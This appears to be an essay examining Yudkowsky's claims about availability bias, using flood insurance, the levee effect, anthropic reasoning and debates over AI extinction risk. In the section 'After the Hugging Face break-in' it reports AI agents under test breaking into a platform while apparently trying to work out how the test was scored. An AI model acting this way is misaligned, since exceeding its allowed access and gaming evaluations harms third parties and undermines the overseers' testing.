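*Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does* (Bellaver, Costantini and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 550,000 house sales with mortgages in Italy. Repeated flooding over the years lowered prices in areas at risk, by up to 4 per cent in the most frequently flooded regions, but individual floods did not. Buyers there seem to respond more to a long record of floods than to the latest one, which differs from the pattern of sudden fear that fades, though buying a house is a much bigger decision than buying a yearly insurance policy.

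### Other reasons to go without

Most Americans at risk of flooding have no flood insurance. *InsurAgent* (2025) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the federal programme covers 18 per cent of properties in high-risk zones and 4 per cent outside them. Yudkowsky attributes this to people's inability to imagine the flood. In support, he says that they refuse even cheap, heavily subsidised cover.

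That description suits the early 1970s, when Kunreuther reported that people were turning down highly subsidised policies. It is a poor description of the programme Gallagher studied. He reported that most premiums were 30 to 40 per cent above the expected damage, to cover running costs, and that owners of older buildings paid roughly the expected damage. But the programme calculated those rates for about ten broad flood zones, so a rate that was fair for a whole zone could still have been far too low for its most exposed houses.

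The Risk Rating 2.0 reform now prices each property separately. Many owners had been paying less than their full rate, and their premiums rise by at most 18 per cent a year until they reach it, while new customers pay the full rate at once (Carrier Management, 2025). Insurance Business' *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis* cites an official estimate that the change will take until 2037. Many existing customers therefore still have a subsidy that is unavailable to someone deciding whether to buy a first policy.

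People do care about the price of flood insurance. Frank (2025) reports in *Homeowners drop flood insurance as FEMA rates rise* that nearly a quarter of a million households have given up their cover since rates began rising. These households had been paying for insurance, so they evidently thought a flood was possible. Some may be unable to afford the cover, as the steepest declines were in poorer communities.

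For homeowners with large mortgages, going without flood insurance can be a reasonable gamble. If they owe almost as much as the house is worth and a flood destroys it, they can default and leave much of the loss to the lender. Liao and Mulder (2024) show in *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand* that insurance take-up rose and fell with owners' equity during the American housing boom and bust. The availability heuristic would not predict this, because a change in house prices does not change how easily people recall a flood.

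Other people may be counting on help. Kates found that residents were less bothered by the prospect of bearing a loss when the community provided relief. Federal aid to homeowners after a declared disaster is mostly low-interest loans, plus cash for temporary and emergency expenses, so anyone who expects it to replace insurance will probably be disappointed.

Homeowners may also consider the risk one year at a time, when they renew their flood insurance. The chance of a hundred-year flood in any year is only 1 per cent, which some will treat as zero. They might think differently about a 26 per cent chance over the life of a 30-year mortgage. Their mistake would be about how small chances add up, and they could make it even if they vividly remembered the last flood.

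### The levee effect

The fifth step of the argument is about how flood defences can increase average losses even when they work. Suppose small floods cost a valley $1 million every five years, and a large one costs $10 million every hundred years. The average loss is $0.2 million a year from small floods and $0.1 million from large ones, or $0.3 million in total. A dam then stops all the small floods but cannot hold back the large one. People build on the dry land, so a large flood now does $50 million of damage. The average loss rises to $0.5 million a year, although floods have become much rarer.

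In this example the dam reduces average losses unless damage from the large flood triples or more. Whether real dams and levees increase average losses depends on how much people build behind them and how often the defences fail. Yudkowsky, following the geographers Burton, Kates and White, presents the rise in average damage as a general fact.

The evidence that levees increase flood damage is thin. In 1962, Kates noted that average flood damage in the United States had not fallen despite 25 years of heavy federal spending on flood control. He suggested that better records, a run of bad floods and new building on flood plains had all contributed. Pielke shows that American flood damage, adjusted for inflation, kept rising through the twentieth century, but he warns that such totals are a poor measure of how exposed people are. A richer and more populous country would lose more to floods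 with or without levees. Pielke takes the term "levee effect" from the geographer Graham Tobin, who defined it in 1995 and observed that nobody had yet studied it comprehensively.

There is better evidence that levees encourage building. Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Reversal of the Levee Effect towards Sustainable Floodplain Management*, found that development on American flood plains sped up after levees were built, and by more than in the surrounding counties. That confirms one step in the argument, but it doesn't show that total losses usually rise, which would take a comparison with similar unprotected valleys over many decades. Levees can also raise the water level itself, an effect that doesn't depend on how people remember past floods. In 1993 the Mississippi at St Louis reached its highest recorded level without carrying its largest volume of water, because communities now occupied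 land where earlier floods had spread out.

In the comments under the essay, Robin Hanson asked whether dams made the largest floods worse by leading people to prepare less. Many years later another reader, Jacopo Baima, replied that the extra damage comes from extra building, whose benefits may well outweigh the losses. An American government task force had made much the same point in 1966, adding that some activities are possible only beside a river.

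In the example above, once the dam exists, the new building adds $0.4 million a year to expected losses. If homes and businesses on that land produce over $0.4 million a year more than they would elsewhere, the valley gains by building there, even though flood damage is higher than before the dam. Rising damage alone therefore doesn't prove that anyone has misjudged the risk. Building where the losses exceed the gains would suggest misjudgement, but people might do that without any bias if taxpayers or subsidised insurance paid for the flood damage. Baima suggested compulsory, unsubsidised insurance, so that people who build on the flood plain pay for the danger whether or not they can imagine it, though he doubted that voters would accept it.

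## From floods to human extinction and AI

Yudkowsky goes straight from floods to suggesting that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it. In a footnote, Yudkowsky mentions a possible near miss, the eruption of the Toba supervolcano around 73,000 BCE. Genetic research from 1998 suggested that only a few thousand people survived it. Even if that estimate is right, nobody had yet invented writing, so later generations had no memory of the disaster.

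### No record and no witnesses

Someone who neglects the hundred-year flood can correct the mistake by checking the records of that river or similar ones, and researchers can use the same records to show that it was a mistake. Human extinction has no such record, so nobody can measure whether people underestimate the risk, or by how much. Researchers have found that people underestimate floods, but the claim that they also underestimate extinction is a conjecture, and Yudkowsky words it as one.

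A family new to a valley can ask the neighbours about past floods, but no one could ever remember a human extinction. If people judged only by the examples they can recall, every generation would put the risk of extinction at about zero, an error the essay calls absurdity bias. But Tversky and Kahneman's definition of availability also covers events that people imagine, and most people can easily imagine the end of the world. We therefore can't tell from the lack of past examples whether people rate the risk too low or too high.

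### What survivors can learn from surviving

Availability is a fault in human judgement, but *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes a problem that would mislead even a perfect statistician. People can only study the past of a planet where people are still alive, so their records can't include the worst disasters, those that would have killed everyone.

Their worked example is easiest to follow with 2,000 imaginary planets. Over a million years, each planet has a 50 per cent chance of a Toba-scale eruption, which its inhabitants have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Eruptions occur on 1,000 planets, and 100 of those still have inhabitants afterwards. The 1,000 planets without an eruption all keep their inhabitants. That leaves 1,100 planets with someone to study the rocks. Only 100 of them, or 9 per cent, have rocks that show an eruption, although the real chance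 of one was 5.5 times as high.

If *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors who find the disaster in their past is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). For any *P* below 1, this share falls towards zero as *Q* does. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. For instance, nobody will ever find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck the Earth in the last million years. Astronomers can partly get round this by looking for the asteroids themselves.

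The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the problem disappears once survivors treat their survival as evidence. He accepts that, among planets that have survived a long time, the true rate of disasters tends to be higher than the recorded rate. But long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and in his analysis the two effects cancel out.

To see how, suppose a geologist thinks the chance of a huge eruption in any million years is either 10 per cent or 50 per cent, and finds no trace of one in ten million years. The chance of finding no trace is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35 per cent, if the lower figure is right, and 0.5 to the power of 10, or about 0.1 per cent, if the higher figure is right. The record is therefore more than 350 times as likely under the lower figure. Had there been eruptions, the geologist would also have to allow for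 having survived them, but the chance of surviving a given number of eruptions is the same under both hypotheses, so it would not affect the comparison. Thomas imagines a Martian, whose existence never depended on the Earth's volcanoes, studying the same rocks, and thinks the Martian and the geologist should reach the same answer.

The disagreement is about whether survivors may count their own existence as evidence. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark argued in 2005 that they may not, because observers will always find that they have survived, however dangerous their part of the universe is. Likewise, a fisherman whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has those holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish.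 His reply is persuasive, at least for simple models like these, because a theory on which life would almost certainly have died out should lose credibility when life has survived.

Whoever is right, the argument is about natural risks such as volcanoes and asteroids. Ćirković and colleagues list AI among the possible causes of extinction but deal mainly with natural ones, and Thomas says there is little evidence about dangers from new technology. Ten million years without an AI catastrophe give no reassurance, because AI did not exist for nearly all of that time.

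### How talk can inflate a risk

If people judge extinction by how easily they can imagine it, then anything that helps them imagine it should raise their estimates, even if it adds no evidence. Slovic and colleagues give an example from the 1970s, after biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Leading researchers drew public attention to a remote risk of contamination by the new organisms, and soon regretted it. According to a 1978 account that Slovic and colleagues quote, people first praised the scientists for being responsible. Then the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, much of the debate lost sight of the fact that the dangers were hypothetical, and the scientists came to be seen as villains. This is one observer's account, and it doesn't measure what the public believed before and after, but the mechanism is plausible.

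In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe how such a fear can grow through repetition, in what they call an availability cascade. It begins when some people voice a belief and others repeat it. Each repetition makes the belief easier to recall and makes it seem more plausible, so still more people repeat it. Some do so because they assume that others know more, and some because they want approval or fear criticism. Activists, companies and officials can set off a cascade on purpose. The scares that Kuran and Sunstein consider out of proportion include those over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State and over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples.

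They don't think people who join a cascade are stupid, since relying on others is often sensible when one knows little. They also say these campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and give the American civil rights struggle as one example. So we can't tell whether a belief is true just from knowing that it spread by a cascade.

Concern about AI has some of the same features. In 2023 many experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement fits Kuran and Sunstein's description of an availability campaign. But its organisers said it was meant to make concern about the worst risks easier to voice, and if they were right that such concern had been hard to voice, social pressure had until then been making the danger seem smaller. By March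 2026, according to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), people had moved on to using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties. That is an impression rather than a measurement, but the shift resembles the fall in flood insurance sales in the years after a flood.

The psychologist Steven Pinker uses availability to argue that people worry too much about such things. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he says that people are bad at judging small probabilities and play out scenarios in their heads instead, so a science-fiction plot can worry them as much as a genuine hazard. He adds that commentators gain a reputation for seriousness by predicting doom. His example is the Y2K scare, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars on reprogramming, yet many countries and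 small businesses that had not prepared had no problems either. Pinker thinks that exotic fears draw attention away from climate change and nuclear war, and that false alarms can do great harm, as when American fear of a non-existent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s.

Pinker puts extinction by AI in the same class as Y2K, for reasons unrelated to availability. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, that engineers able to build an all-powerful machine would not be foolish enough to give it control untested, and that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would not misunderstand its instructions. A reader who rejects these arguments can still fear AI while accepting everything he says about the psychology of doom. If the arguments are accepted, the psychology is needed only to explain why other people are worried.

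In 2019, Pinker also argued in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that no existing AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". This was true, but a homeowner who has seen thirty years without a flood reasons the same way, and the reasoning is weaker for AI because AI programs change much more than a river does.

Yudkowsky is on the other side of this dispute, yet he made a similar complaint about imagination in 2007. He wrote that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first response mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. People treat the events in such films as a precedent, as if they had happened somewhere else, perhaps on another planet, even though they don't believe the films are forecasts. Because a film needs a plot, it directs attention to a long war between humans and robots and to who will win.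 Fiction can therefore make people overrate the risk of such a war and never think of a sudden extinction with no battle.

### More detail or more causes

Experiments described in Yudkowsky's chapter show how a vivid scenario can distort estimates. At a conference in the early 1980s, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave significantly higher figures, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. In another study, American business students due to visit Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights, and only $7.44 for the entire trip.

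By the same logic, people might give a higher probability to a detailed story about AI killing everyone than to human extinction from any cause. Yudkowsky warns that detail can also create false confidence. A plan for keeping a technology safe may sound convincing because it has five specific parts, even though the failure of any one would be fatal.

People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, which lowers their estimates of extinction risk. If seven independent dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 1 minus 0.9 to the power of 7, or 52 per cent. Yudkowsky points out that extinction within a century is an event of this kind, because any of several causes could bring it about, including one that nobody has thought of.

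In a follow-up to Slovic and colleagues' experiment on cars that fail to start, people who saw a shortened diagram of possible causes thought a failure less likely overall than people who saw the full one. A longer list of ways humanity could die out would presumably raise estimates of extinction risk too. Pinker regards that as inflation, but on Yudkowsky's account it could be a correction for causes that people had overlooked. A breakdown service's records could show which group's estimates for cars were more accurate, but there are no such records for human extinction.

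Opinion polls complicate the claim that people neglect the risk of extinction. Pinker cites polls from the 2010s in which about one person in seven worldwide, and at least one in four Americans, expected the world to end in their lifetime. Those people were not treating the unprecedented as impossible. However, some may have been thinking of Judgement Day, and the share of people who expect the end doesn't measure the average probability that people assign to extinction. *Precautions against What?* (Sunstein 2005) explains differences of this kind between countries partly by availability, since different dangers are memorable in different countries.

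Expert forecasts are a poor standard for judging the public. In a 2017 survey that Yudkowsky cites, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years. Others, asked about every task instead, gave even odds within 44 years. A reader of his essay pointed out that the first group had already considered several occupations one by one, which may have led them to give a later date. These forecasts were about when such machines would arrive, and experts have even less evidence about how dangerous they would be.

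Availability can therefore make someone's estimate of a risk too low or too high, and predicting which requires knowing what that person has seen, read and imagined. Even proof that people are biased is little guide to the size of the risk. If they put the chance of a disaster at zero when it is really one in a billion, they are underestimating it but are still right not to worry.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

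In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the independent evaluator METR (2026), found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", which implies that worse may follow. According to the fourth step of Yudkowsky's argument, people would instead treat the worst incident so far as the limit and guard only against a repeat. He describes a similar response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The American aviation authority banned box cutters from aircraft, and people learned not to let hijacked planes fly over cities, but in Yudkowsky's view they did not learn to prepare for the unexpected. The equivalent for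 AI would be to isolate test systems better and do nothing else.

Some specialists expected worse. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Two months later, a wide range of public figures signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which condemns the AI company Anthropic for racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) dates the statement to 18 November, shortly before the company was due to sell shares to the public.

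Pinker and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, both signed it. The statement attributes the warning to Anthropic, and people can think the company hypocritical without believing the warning, so Pinker's signature doesn't mean he has changed his mind about extinction. The statement also doesn't mention the break-in, so it is weak evidence of how anyone reacted to the events of July.

Specialists are also the wrong people for testing the fourth step, since many of them already expected worse before July. A better test would ask the same members of the public, before and after an incident, how likely they think an incident of that size is and how likely they think a catastrophe is. If Yudkowsky is right, the first estimate should rise and the second should hardly move. If both rose, people would be treating the incident as a sign of worse to come, though it would still be hard to tell whether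 they had learned something or were just reacting to a vivid story.

The break-in has made Pinker's remark about the lab outdated. The agents showed no sign of the will to dominate, which he considers peculiar to humans, and that supports his view. But he also relies on engineers to test systems before trusting them with power, and the break-in happened during a test.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

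In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October 2017, Yudkowsky gave a different explanation of why people fail to act on a danger. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. 75 per cent of students who were alone responded to the smoke, but only 10 per cent did when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that people glance round to see whether others are alarmed, and because everyone is trying to look calm, nobody moves. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people leave when it rings because they know that nobody will think them foolish.

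He predicts that there will be no such alarm before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Sceptics can always say that the latest task a computer has mastered was easier than it looked, as they reasonably did when one beat the world chess champion in 1997. Even people close to an invention can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

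The smoke in this comparison stands for signs that such AI is close, whereas the break-in was evidence of the harm that existing systems can do. One reader suggested in a comment on the essay that an accident on the scale of Chernobyl might serve as the alarm. The break-in was much smaller than that, and people can still argue about what it meant.

Yudkowsky's later account makes availability less important. The students could see the smoke, and those who sat still could easily imagine a fire. If he is right, a vivid incident won't move people to act on AI unless they also believe that others are taking the risk seriously. Flood insurance is different because people can buy it privately without risking ridicule, so forgetting may well explain more of the failure to buy it than embarrassment does.

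His advice is to start work without waiting for agreement. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the essay as saying that people who wait will at best act too late to help much. But early action seldom produces proof that it was needed. Pinker compares the Y2K programmers who took credit for a quiet New Year to a salesman of elephant repellent. Yudkowsky's chapter quotes the writer Nassim Taleb, who points out that when a costly precaution works, nothing happens, and no one can tell whether anything would have happened without it.
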